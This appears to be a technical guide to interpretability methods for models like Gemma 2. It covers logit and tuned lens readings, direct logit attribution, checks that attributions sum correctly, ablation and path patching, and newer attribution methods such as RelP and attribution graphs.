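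An analyst can take that measurement on the prompts being studied. A capped score between −15.8 and 15.8 means the slope was above 0.9. The count should exclude masked positions, which TransformerLens records as minus infinity, and give more weight to keys that received more attention. At a raw score of −60 the slope is well below 0.9, but if another key scores 20, the key at −60 receives almost no attention with or without the cap.

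## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

Direct logit attribution (DLA) starts from the final residual vector. To see how a prediction develops before that point, analysts use the logit lens, which treats an intermediate residual vector h as if it were the final one. For a model like Gemma 2, the formula is

lens(h) = cap(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the final RMSNorm including its gain, W_U is the unembedding and cap is the final soft cap.

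*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that applying the logit lens is the same as zeroing everything the later layers add to the residual stream. This holds for Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because their output norms act on each sublayer's output before it is added to the stream. It fails when a model normalises the stream after each addition, as the original transformer does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapted the lens to a chess network of that kind by zeroing the later sublayers' outputs but keeping the later norms, without their biases.

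A real model continues past layer 10. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest there, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens. A reading also covers only one position, while later attention layers can bring in information from others. In an example from *Whose Effect Is It?*, two film reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Copying the layer 2 state at either word alone from one run to the other moved the model's answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

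### Norm, scale and cap

Researchers usually show the top token at each layer with one number, such as its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution. Some of these outputs are more sensitive than others to how the analyst implements the lens.

| Change to the lens | Top token and ranks | Probability and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the final gain, or use another norm's gain | Can change | Can change |
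| Divide by a different scale | Stay the same | Change |
| Leave out the cap | Stay the same | Change |

As in DLA, the gain can reorder the tokens, but the scale and the cap can't.

Leaving out the cap raises the top token's probability and lowers the distribution's entropy. Dividing by a smaller scale has the same effect.

For example, suppose the dot products of h with the folded unembedding vectors of tokens A and B are 40 and 30, the scale of h is 2, and the scale of the final residual vector is 4. The table gives the odds of A over B.

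| Scale | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of h | 148 to 1 | 37 to 1 |
| Final scale | 12 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

A is ahead in all four cases, but the odds vary by a factor of 15. An analyst who reports probabilities should normalise h by its own scale and apply the cap, because the model treats its final vector the same way.

*LLM Microscope* (2025) writes the lens as W_U · h, with no norm. Code that follows this formula leaves out both the gain and the scale, so it can return the wrong top token.

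Applying the final norm twice is another easy mistake. Hugging Face's code returns the last residual vector of a Llama or Gemma model with the final norm already applied, so a second pass multiplies it by the gain again. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a good safeguard, which is to check on every prompt that the last reading reproduces the model's output distribution. On Gemma 2 this check also detects a missing cap if it compares probabilities and not just top tokens.

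### A change in the reading is not a layer's DLA

Suppose the last layer changes the stream from (3, 0) to (3, 4). The token's unembedding vector is (1, 1), all gains are 1 and there is no cap.

| Scale used | Reading before | Reading after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector's own scale | 1.41 | 1.98 | 0.57 |
| Final scale for both | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.13 |

The layer wrote (0, 4), which has a DLA of 1.13. The ordinary lens's reading changes by only half that, because the write also lengthened the stream, which shrank the contribution of what was already there. This change equals the direct effect of the write only because this is the last layer. For an earlier layer, the change generally equals neither the DLA nor the direct effect, because the stream's scale after that layer isn't the final scale.

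In general, if a layer writes w and changes the scale from s to s′, the raw reading changes by

u · w / s′ − (1 − s / s′) × previous reading

In the example, this is 1.13 − 0.4 × 1.41 = 0.57. A layer that writes nothing along u but increases the norm of the residual stream will still lower a positive reading, so a falling lens curve is not evidence that a layer wrote against the token.

Dividing every raw reading by the final RMSNorm scale makes the change in the reading across each layer equal to that layer's DLA, but the early readings then no longer show what the model would output if it stopped there. Applying the soft cap to the readings breaks this equality again, because the change credited to a layer then depends on how far earlier layers had already moved the logit along the cap's curve.

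*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes the target's probability to layers. It starts from a baseline vector and credits each chosen layer with the change in that probability since the previous chosen layer. Nguyen derives the method from integrated gradients, but the default version reduces to subtracting each lens reading from the next. When Llama-3.2-1B answers a question about the capital of Vietnam, the segment ending at layer 12 receives 0.96 of the probability of the word "capital", and layer 14 receives −0.08.

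These credits always add up to the total change in probability, and would still do so with Gemma 2's cap in the formula. Successive differences in any function of the stream add up in the same way, so the exact sum doesn't show that the credits identify the layers responsible. Nguyen proposes ablation experiments to test whether they do, and acknowledges that the method leaves out whatever a layer contributes through later blocks. The credits also depend on which layers the analyst includes.

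### How the stream's growth affects readings

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work that found exponential growth in several models. This growth lowers the lens reading of any token whose logit the new writes don't raise. It also makes an early write look more important in an early reading than it is for the final logit. If the norm later quadruples, a write that contributed 4 units to an early raw reading has a DLA of 1.

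*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured this growth in three models. The last column, calculated from the growth per layer, shows how much a positive raw reading falls when a layer writes nothing along the token's direction.

| Model | Growth over the layers analysed | Growth per layer | Fall in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 11.1% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 times | 7.7% | 7% |
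| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | 32.6% | 25% |

The totals don't describe the full depth of each model, since 26 blocks at Gemma 2's rate would lengthen the stream about sevenfold. Still, Gemma 2's stream grows the least on both measures. Its output norms are a likely reason, because Kim and colleagues trained otherwise similar models and found much slower growth in those with such norms. But the three models here also differ in other ways, including the constant that lengthens Gemma's embeddings.

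Output norms also affect which layers can change a logit lens reading. If every sublayer added an unrelated vector of the same length, the tenth sublayer would lengthen the stream by about 5% and the fiftieth by only 1%, ignoring the embedding. Late layers would then have little influence on the stream's direction unless their output gains were larger. If the stream's length grows exponentially at a steady rate, every layer has the same relative influence.

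Real pre-norm models don't follow the exponential pattern exactly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's write relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle layers and stays low until the last few. A lens curve that is flat for many layers and then moves abruptly may partly reflect these changes in relative size.

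*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports an experiment that replaced the output norms in trained Gemma 3 models with identity functions. The measure of effective depth then fell below its reference value at every model size, with gaps of 47% to 49%. This confirms that the norms strongly shape the residual stream of a trained Gemma model. It doesn't show how a model trained without them would behave, because the remaining weights were trained with the norms in place.

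### Reading a single component

Some analysts apply the lens to the output of one attention layer or MLP instead of the whole stream. If the norm computes its scale from that output alone, it rescales the vector to the same length as the normalised stream, however small the output was. The table continues the example above, with a final scale of 3.54.

| Component write | Reading with its own scale | DLA |
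|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| (0, 0.04) | 1.41 | 0.01 |

The second write barely affects the output, but it has the same reading as a write 100 times larger. Self-normalised readings also aren't additive. The writes (3, 0) and (0, 4) each have a reading of 1.41, while their sum has a reading of 1.98.

A self-normalised reading can show which tokens a write favours, but not how strongly, since the write's scale doesn't affect the tokens' order. The frozen final scale preserves the size of the write, but makes entropy uninformative for small writes. As a write shrinks, all its logits approach zero and the entropy approaches its maximum, 12.45 nats for Gemma 2's vocabulary.

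In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) use self-normalised readings to detect hallucinated answers. At each layer they apply the final norm separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the stream, and record the entropy of each reading. They acknowledge that a reading of an isolated write isn't a next-token prediction. Its entropy measures how concentrated the token distribution would be if the write were scaled to full length, so a sharp attention reading may come from an output that is too small to matter.

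### What the tuned lens corrects

The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, adds a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = lens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the readings match the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives two main reasons for the extra map. First, what the later layers add to the residual stream may be far from zero on average. Leaving it out can give the final norm an unusual input, and b can supply the missing average. Second, layers represent information in different directions, and A translates one layer's directions into those of the last layer.

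The tuned lens was designed to correct large errors in the logit lens. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence in most layers. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models compared in the paper differed by only 0.0068 bits. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. Gemma 2's shared embedding matrix may encourage this error, so an analyst should check whether an early top token just repeats the input.

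An accurate tuned-lens reading shows that h contains enough information to predict the output. It doesn't show that the model has already computed its prediction by that layer, although the paper found that directions with a strong influence on the tuned lens also tended to influence the model's output. Changes between readings still can't be treated as contributions, because the final norm recomputes its scale for each reading and each layer has its own map, so the same vector can give different readings at two successive layers.

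A tuned lens for Gemma 2 should include the logit soft cap during training. Without it, the learned map would have to use uncapped logits to match probabilities computed from capped ones. It couldn't reduce the logits by shrinking Ah + b, because the final RMSNorm would restore the vector's length.

More recent evidence suggests that the logit lens is sometimes good enough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used it to show that predictions of rare tokens settle at later layers than predictions of common ones, then repeated the analysis with tuned lenses. Both methods showed the delay in all five Pythia models, and the tuned-lens delay was 0.73 to 1.25 times as long as the logit-lens delay. Pythia has neither output norms nor a logit cap, so the agreement may not carry over to Gemma 2.

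### Layers that cancel the preceding layer's write

Even a correctly computed reading can include content that the next layer removes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues looked for this in seven model families in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). For each token, they took the vector that each block adds to the stream and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of these vectors. They then averaged the similarities over about 100,000 tokens.

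Writes from adjacent blocks had an average similarity of about −0.2, and the lowest values reached −0.4. Blocks further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Patrawala and colleagues paired writes from different tokens in Llama, the average similarity was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

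If two adjacent writes are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. This is an average, and the effect varies by direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer tended to remove some directions of the preceding write almost completely and to strengthen others by about half. When the researchers doubled a layer's write before the next layer read it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer is responding to the first rather than opposing it by coincidence.

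A token that rises in the lens after one layer and disappears after the next may be a candidate that the second layer suppressed. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this interpretation but say they haven't tested it. In a DLA chart, the same process can give two adjacent layers large contributions of opposite sign, so their sum may be more informative than either alone.

Normalisation could plausibly cause the cancellation. An input norm removes information about the residual stream's length, so the sublayer might write too much and the next layer might then remove the excess. Patrawala and colleagues examined this by comparing successive generations of two model families.

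| Model | Norm placement | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | Input | Present |
| Gemma 2 | Input and output | More pronounced |
| OLMo | Input | Present |
| OLMo 2 | Output | Still strong |

OLMo 2 is the more informative case because its MLPs read the stream without an input norm and can therefore respond to its length. GPT-2 also has input norms but doesn't show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that hidden length can't fully explain the cancellation. That seems right, but the comparison isn't an ablation, since the generations also differ in training data and other design choices. Output norms might encourage cancellation, because a sublayer with little to add must still write a vector of roughly its usual length, but the comparison can't test that.

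The pattern also depends on training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. It also developed gradually in two sizes of OLMo 2.

In the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Gemma 2, Patrawala and colleagues counted how many of the 25 pairs of adjacent blocks had a similarity below −0.1 for each token. The average was 17.9 for a space and about 15 to 17 for most digits, compared with 8.9 for "improve" and 1 for the marker that opens a text. Readings at digits and punctuation probably contain more short-lived content than readings at ordinary words.

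### Lens results on Gemma models

Three studies from 2026 applied the lens to Gemma models for different purposes. Yang and colleagues included Gemma 2 9B in their hallucination tests. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B and 9B to investigate why models miscount the letters in a word. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of an agent's original premise after the agent had given in to a majority, in a set of models that included a Gemma model.

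| Study | Norm | Cap in the formula | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Final norm, with each vector's own scale | No | Entropy |
| Datta and colleagues | The norm "corresponding" to each recording point | No | Probability gap |
| *Silent Dissent* | Final norm, after a linear map | No | Rank |

If Yang and colleagues' code follows their formula, their entropies for Gemma 2 are too low, including the one for the last layer. They also describe a block without output norms, so it is unclear whether they recorded Gemma's attention and MLP outputs before or after those norms. Self-normalisation removes the difference in length between the two, but the output norms' gain can still change the entropy.

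The detector still worked well on Gemma 2. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspect than a random supported one, was 0.91 to 0.94 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the strongest earlier method. A classifier can learn from any signal that differs consistently between hallucinated and supported answers, so this success doesn't show that the entropies match the model's own uncertainty.

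Datta and colleagues read the residual stream before the attention layer and before the MLP of each block. If the "corresponding" norm is the one at that point in the block, its gain differs from the final norm's, which could change even the top token. However, they used TransformerLens, which by default folds these gains into the weights when it loads a model, so either norm gives the same result.

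Omitting the cap matters more, because they report the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. The omission can change the size of this gap but not its sign. The gap can also widen in late layers because the whole distribution becomes more concentrated, even if no component lowers the correct count's logit. Their conclusion that late MLPs suppress the right answer therefore depends more on their activation patching, which measures each component's effect separately.

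*Silent Dissent* uses a newer variant, the Jacobian lens:

W_U · norm(Jh)

Here J is the average derivative of the final residual vector with respect to h, measured on ordinary text. It approximates how a small change in h would affect the final residual vector after passing through the later layers, including their output norms. The available J for Gemma came from the base model, so the researchers estimated a new one for the instruction-tuned version from 100 text sequences.

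The premise in this study is a named entity. The researchers checked whether the first token of any main word in the entity's name ranked among the top 100 tokens more often than for a control entity. This test uses only ranks, so the scale and the cap cannot affect it, but an error in J or in the final gain could.

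## Checking an attribution and choosing another method when it fails

An attribution on Gemma 2 needs the final gain with its offset, a scale for each output norm and a final scale. Leaving one out raises no error and still produces reasonable-looking numbers. But the contributions should add up to known quantities at several points in the model, so an analyst can find most mistakes by comparing the sums with those quantities.

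### Five tests in order

Each test in the table relies on the ones before it, so the analyst should fix a failure before running the next test. The second column assumes 32-bit precision.

| Test | Error if correct | Likely cause of a failure | Size of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processed and original models give the same logits | About 0.001 | Centred weights, or a gain without its offset | Varies, and can change the top token |
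| The embedding and sublayer writes sum to the final residual vector | About 10⁻⁷ of the change across a block | Outputs recorded before the output norm | 0.94 of that change on Gemma 2 |
| The heads' writes sum to their layer's write | Below 10⁻⁶ of the write | Output norm left out, or computed head by head | A total about three times too large on OLMo 3 |
| The contributions sum to the raw logit | Reconstruction ratio within about 0.001 of 1 | Comparison with the capped logit, or a gradient taken through the final scale | A ratio of 1.58 at a raw logit of 42, or a ratio near 0 |
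| Capping the sum gives the released model's logit | About 0.001 | A missing or wrong cap | 42 instead of 26.6 |

When the outputs of the processed and original models differ, the pattern of the differences helps to identify the cause. If every token's raw logit differs by the same amount, the processing has centred the unembedding. Differences that vary between tokens suggest a wrong gain or centred writing weights. The outputs can also match but be wrong if both models skip the attention cap, so the original should run with eager attention.

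When checking the residual stream, testing each block separately before adding up the whole model makes it possible to see which block causes a failure. If every block passes but the total is wrong, the error is probably in the embedding. For example, the script may have left out the embedding's constant multiplier.

For the heads, Reblitz-Richardson also tested the output-norm correction on its own and found agreement to 10⁻⁹. That is finer than 32-bit rounding normally allows, so an analyst who copies this test should run it in 64-bit arithmetic, where any remaining error suggests a mistake in the algebra. A companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), reports a ratio of 1.0008 on Llama 3.1 without any correction. Running the same script on a model without output norms is a useful control, because output norms can't be the cause of a failure there.

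Comparing the sum of contributions with the logit is most informative for several tokens at one position. A wrong final scale multiplies every token's total by the same factor, while a wrong gain makes the ratio of total to logit differ between tokens. If the analyst has mistakenly used capped logits for the comparison, the ratio rises with the size of the logit.

Testing the cap requires a token with a large logit, since a cap of 30 only changes a raw logit of 3 to 2.99. But this test can't replace comparing the sum of the contributions with the raw logit, because the cap's curve is almost flat for large logits. If the contributions sum to 63 when the raw logit is 60, the capped total is only 0.19 too high.

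### Tolerances and rounding

A tolerance needs both an upper and a lower limit because leaving out an output norm can make the total too large or too small, depending on whether the raw outputs are longer or shorter than the normalised ones. On OLMo 3, leaving it out made the total too large.

Reblitz-Richardson's range of 0.90 to 1.10 has both a lower and an upper limit but is still generous. At a raw logit of 42 it allows an error of 4.2, which could hide the loss of several important heads. A better rule requires the absolute error to be well below the smallest contribution the analyst plans to interpret. This rule also works for logit differences close to zero, where ratios become unstable. If the true difference is 0.1, an error of 0.05 can produce a ratio of 1.5.

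A single total can also be right because two mistakes cancel. Comparing whole vectors wherever possible makes this much less likely, because the mistakes would have to cancel in every entry, of which the smallest Gemma 2 has 2,304.

Low precision can make a correct decomposition fail. In bfloat16, the representable numbers between 128 and 256 are 1 apart. If an entry of the stream is 200 and a sublayer adds 0.4, the stored result is still 200, so the recorded stream doesn't include the recorded write. Raw logits between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart, so rounding the final result alone can shift a logit by up to 0.125.

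Repeating the test at 32-bit precision shows whether rounding caused the error. Rounding errors almost disappear, while the error from a missing gain or scale stays about the same. Converting a bfloat16 checkpoint to 32 bits doesn't change its weights, but the outputs will differ slightly from those of the 16-bit run.

### What passing the tests leaves open

If a script swapped the labels of two heads in the same layer, all five tests would still pass, because they only check that the parts add up to the total. Many different ways of dividing the total would meet that condition.

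Even a correctly labelled contribution may differ from the effect of removing the component. For heads in GPT-2 small, the average error was 49%. The tests also provide no evidence that a component's indirect effects are small.

Chen and colleagues found another problem when they traced contributions backwards through GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. First-layer components received high credit on every prompt, with or without the task. On matched control prompts, known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often. For the strongest components outside the circuit, the frequency fell by at most 19 points, and in the first layer neither group changed much.

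The first-layer components therefore behaved like a constant bias. Chen and colleagues used their own tracing method, but the same check works for direct logit attribution (DLA) and takes one extra run. A contribution that is equally large on a control prompt probably doesn't explain how the model solves the task.

### Ablation and path patching

The least compute-intensive way to test a removal is to delete one component's write from the stored final residual vector and recompute the output, including the final scale and the cap. The smallest Gemma 2 has 235 components to test (208 heads, 26 MLPs and the embedding). Computing all 256,000 logits for all 235 removals takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the model once on a 50-token prompt, and computing only two logits per removal takes almost none. The test also checks the analyst's code, because the change in the raw logit should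 match the formula for the direct effect.

To include the responses of later components, the analyst removes a component's write at the layer where it enters the stream and runs the rest of the model. This measures the total effect, and subtracting the direct effect gives the part that passes through later layers. The method requires one run per component and prompt, and it can give later layers a stream unlike any they received in training.

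Path patching, the method that Wang and colleagues used to find the Name Movers, avoids that problem by replacing an output with its value on another prompt. To test whether one head acts through another, the analyst:

1. runs both prompts and stores every component's output;
2. reruns the original prompt with the first head's output from the other prompt, holds everything else at its original value, and records what the second head now computes;
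3. runs the original prompt again with only the second head's output replaced by that result, lets the later layers respond, and measures the change in the logits.

On Gemma 2, the replacement in the second step should come after the output norm, so that it doesn't rescale the other heads in the layer.

A patched effect has a clear causal meaning, but Chen and colleagues point out that each question needs its own counterfactual prompt, and some prompts have no suitable one. The number of routes also grows quickly. The smallest Gemma 2 has 20,800 pairs of an earlier and a later head, even without counting effects on queries, keys and values separately. Path patching is therefore best kept for a few candidates already found by a method that takes less compute.

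### Methods between DLA and patching

When DLA doesn't measure what an analyst needs to know and patching everything would take too much compute, the analyst can choose from several newer methods. Nguyen's IG-Lens divides a probability among layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* estimates direct and indirect effects on a logit, as does relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces an output through learned features.

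| Method | Normalisation scales | Attention weights | Final cap | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-Lens | Recomputed for each reading | Not needed | Absent from the formula, easy to add | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | Frozen | Fixed on the value path, approximated on the query and key paths | Not needed for raw logits | Llama 2 and 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Mistral, GPT-2 Large |
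| RelP | Frozen | Fixed | No rule given | GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2, Gemma 2 2B |
| circuit-tracer | Frozen | Fixed | No rule given | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 up to 14B |

### IG-Lens for probabilities

IG-Lens can show at which depth a token's probability becomes readable, and its numbers sum to the total change. Nguyen uses the average residual vector over the sequence as the baseline. In the example about the capital of Vietnam, the model splits "Hanoi" into two tokens. For the second token, layer 16 receives 0.59, layer 15 0.19 and layer 14 0.18.

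The method applies only the final norm, the unembedding and the softmax to each stored vector, so it doesn't recompute attention. On Gemma 2, the analyst should apply the final-logit cap before the softmax, because otherwise the credits sum to a change in probability that the model didn't produce.

Nguyen confirmed that the sum was exact to about 10⁻⁷ at 32-bit precision and didn't depend on the number of integration steps. Nguyen recommends direct logit attribution (DLA) to readers who want a layer's total causal effect, but DLA leaves out indirect effects too, so those readers need ablation or patching.

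IG-Lens's claim to be the first exact division of a probability across layers also looks doubtful, because *TPA* (2025) had already derived scores that sum exactly to the output probability. *TPA* also divides each attention layer's share among its heads, in proportion to the exponential of each head's logit contribution. Because an exponential is always positive, a head that lowers the logit can still receive positive credit. For example, if a layer raises the probability by 0.30 and its two heads contribute +2 and −2 to the logit, the second head is credited with about 0.005.

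### Relevance propagation for total effects

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* starts from the token's unembedding vector and passes it backwards through the model. At each block, it adds to this vector the directions in which a change to the residual stream would affect the logit through that block's MLP and attention layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the accumulated vector at that depth. The method scores every head and neuron with one forward and one backward pass, and it needs no second prompt.

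The backward pass requires approximations. The method assigns half of each attention head's weight to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths, where it replaces the softmax with a first-order expansion. In the MLPs, it splits the weight equally between the gate and the value that the gate multiplies.

On the "Mary and John" task, the paper compared its attribution scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B with activation patching results. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 among all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect. Attribution therefore works well for choosing candidate heads but not for ranking the rest.

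It was also faster than activation patching. On the same model, it took 129 seconds rather than 5,371 on a set of questions with long passages, and 5 seconds rather than 15 on short prompts.

The evidence that the new method finds the right components is more mixed. The paper scores a ranking by how well the top components alone restore the answer's probability and how much deleting them reduces it. On factual completions, the new method scored 123.5, while ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8. On the name task, the simpler ranking scored higher, 92.9 to 86.9. The score also isn't capped at 100, so, like a one-sided tolerance, it favours subsets that make the answer more probable than the full model does.

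The scores don't add up to the logit either. The softmax approximation loses about 2.3% per layer. Over Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, that would produce an error of about the size the paper reports at the input, where the average normalised error is 0.73 (0 would be exact). An analyst can use these scores to rank components but shouldn't present them as shares of a total.

None of the models tested normalises sublayer outputs or caps its logits. On Gemma 2, which does both, the backward pass would have to include each output norm's gain and frozen scale, as well as the slope of the attention cap on the query and key paths. The final cap matters only if the target is a capped logit rather than a raw one, in which case the analyst must first choose a rule for dividing credit among the components.

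RelP, which has been tried on Gemma 2, estimates what would happen if a component took its value from a second prompt, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Ordinary attribution patching uses the same number of passes, but RelP changes the gradient calculation by holding normalisation scales and attention weights constant, treating each activation function as a fixed multiplier and halving the gradient through gated products.

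Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. RelP agreed better with patching in all eight models, including Gemma 2 2B, although its advantage was smaller for attention outputs. The difference was largest for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the other estimate. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves a correlation unchanged, so these results support the relative sizes of RelP's scores more than their absolute sizes.

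The direction of the replacement also matters when comparing results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses RelP to estimate the effect of restoring original activations in the run on the altered prompt, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues put the altered prompt's activations into the original run.

### Attribution graphs on Gemma 2

An attribution graph shows how individual features lead to an output. *Circuit Tracing* replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a separately trained network that predicts the MLP's output from a small number of active features. It also freezes attention weights and normalisation scales, so each feature's input is a linear function of the token embeddings and earlier features. One backward pass from a feature or logit then gives the exact direct effect of everything before it.

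These effects are exact only under the frozen conditions. Transcoders don't reproduce MLPs perfectly, so the graph contains error nodes for the difference. If much of the influence on a logit comes from error nodes, the total may be right but the explanation is incomplete. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graphs also have the same gap as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

Hanna and colleagues used an intervention to test an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas, and the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Sacramento" became 30%, and the probability of "Austin" fell to 9%. These features can therefore steer the answer, but such large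 changes don't measure how much the Texas features contributed in the normal run.

On Gemma 2, the analyst needs to know whether a transcoder predicts the MLP's output before or after the output norm. If it predicts the output before the norm, calculating each feature's effect requires the norm's gain and the scale of the complete output. The library reads the location from a configuration file supplied with the transcoder. The analyst can check the final cap separately by testing whether the effects entering a logit node, including those of error nodes and any constants, sum to the raw or the capped logit.

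Graphs for Gemma 2 2B need a GPU with about 15 GB of memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, announced in 2026 that version 0.3.1 of the library also supports Gemma 3, but each model still needs its own transcoders. Tracing circuits directly through MLP neurons may avoid this requirement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, although their meanings may be harder to identify.

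### Choosing what to report

The table lists common questions about a model like Gemma 2 and the quantity to use for each. "Final output" means the capped logits or the probabilities computed from them.

| Question | Quantity to report | Work beyond the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Which components wrote towards this token? | DLA of the raw logit, with the reconstruction error | Dot products |
| Which components favoured A over B before the cap? | DLA of the raw logit difference, with both tokens' raw and capped logits | Dot products |
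| What would change if a write vanished at the end of the model? | Change in the final output, with the final scale and cap recomputed | One normalisation and unembedding per component |
| What would the model do without this component? | Change in the final output after ablation with later layers running | One run per component |
| Does one component act through another? | Path-patching effect on the final output | A second prompt and two more runs per route |
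| Why did a head attend to this token? | Split of the raw attention score, with attention weights recomputed after removals | Dot products and a softmax |
| At what depth does the answer become readable? | Logit lens probabilities, or IG-Lens credits if they must sum | One unembedding per layer |
| Which of thousands of components deserve patching? | Ranking from RelP or Layer-wise Target Propagation | One backward pass, plus a second prompt for RelP |
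| Which concepts led to the output? | Attribution graph with its error nodes, and interventions on the main features | Transcoders and many backward passes |
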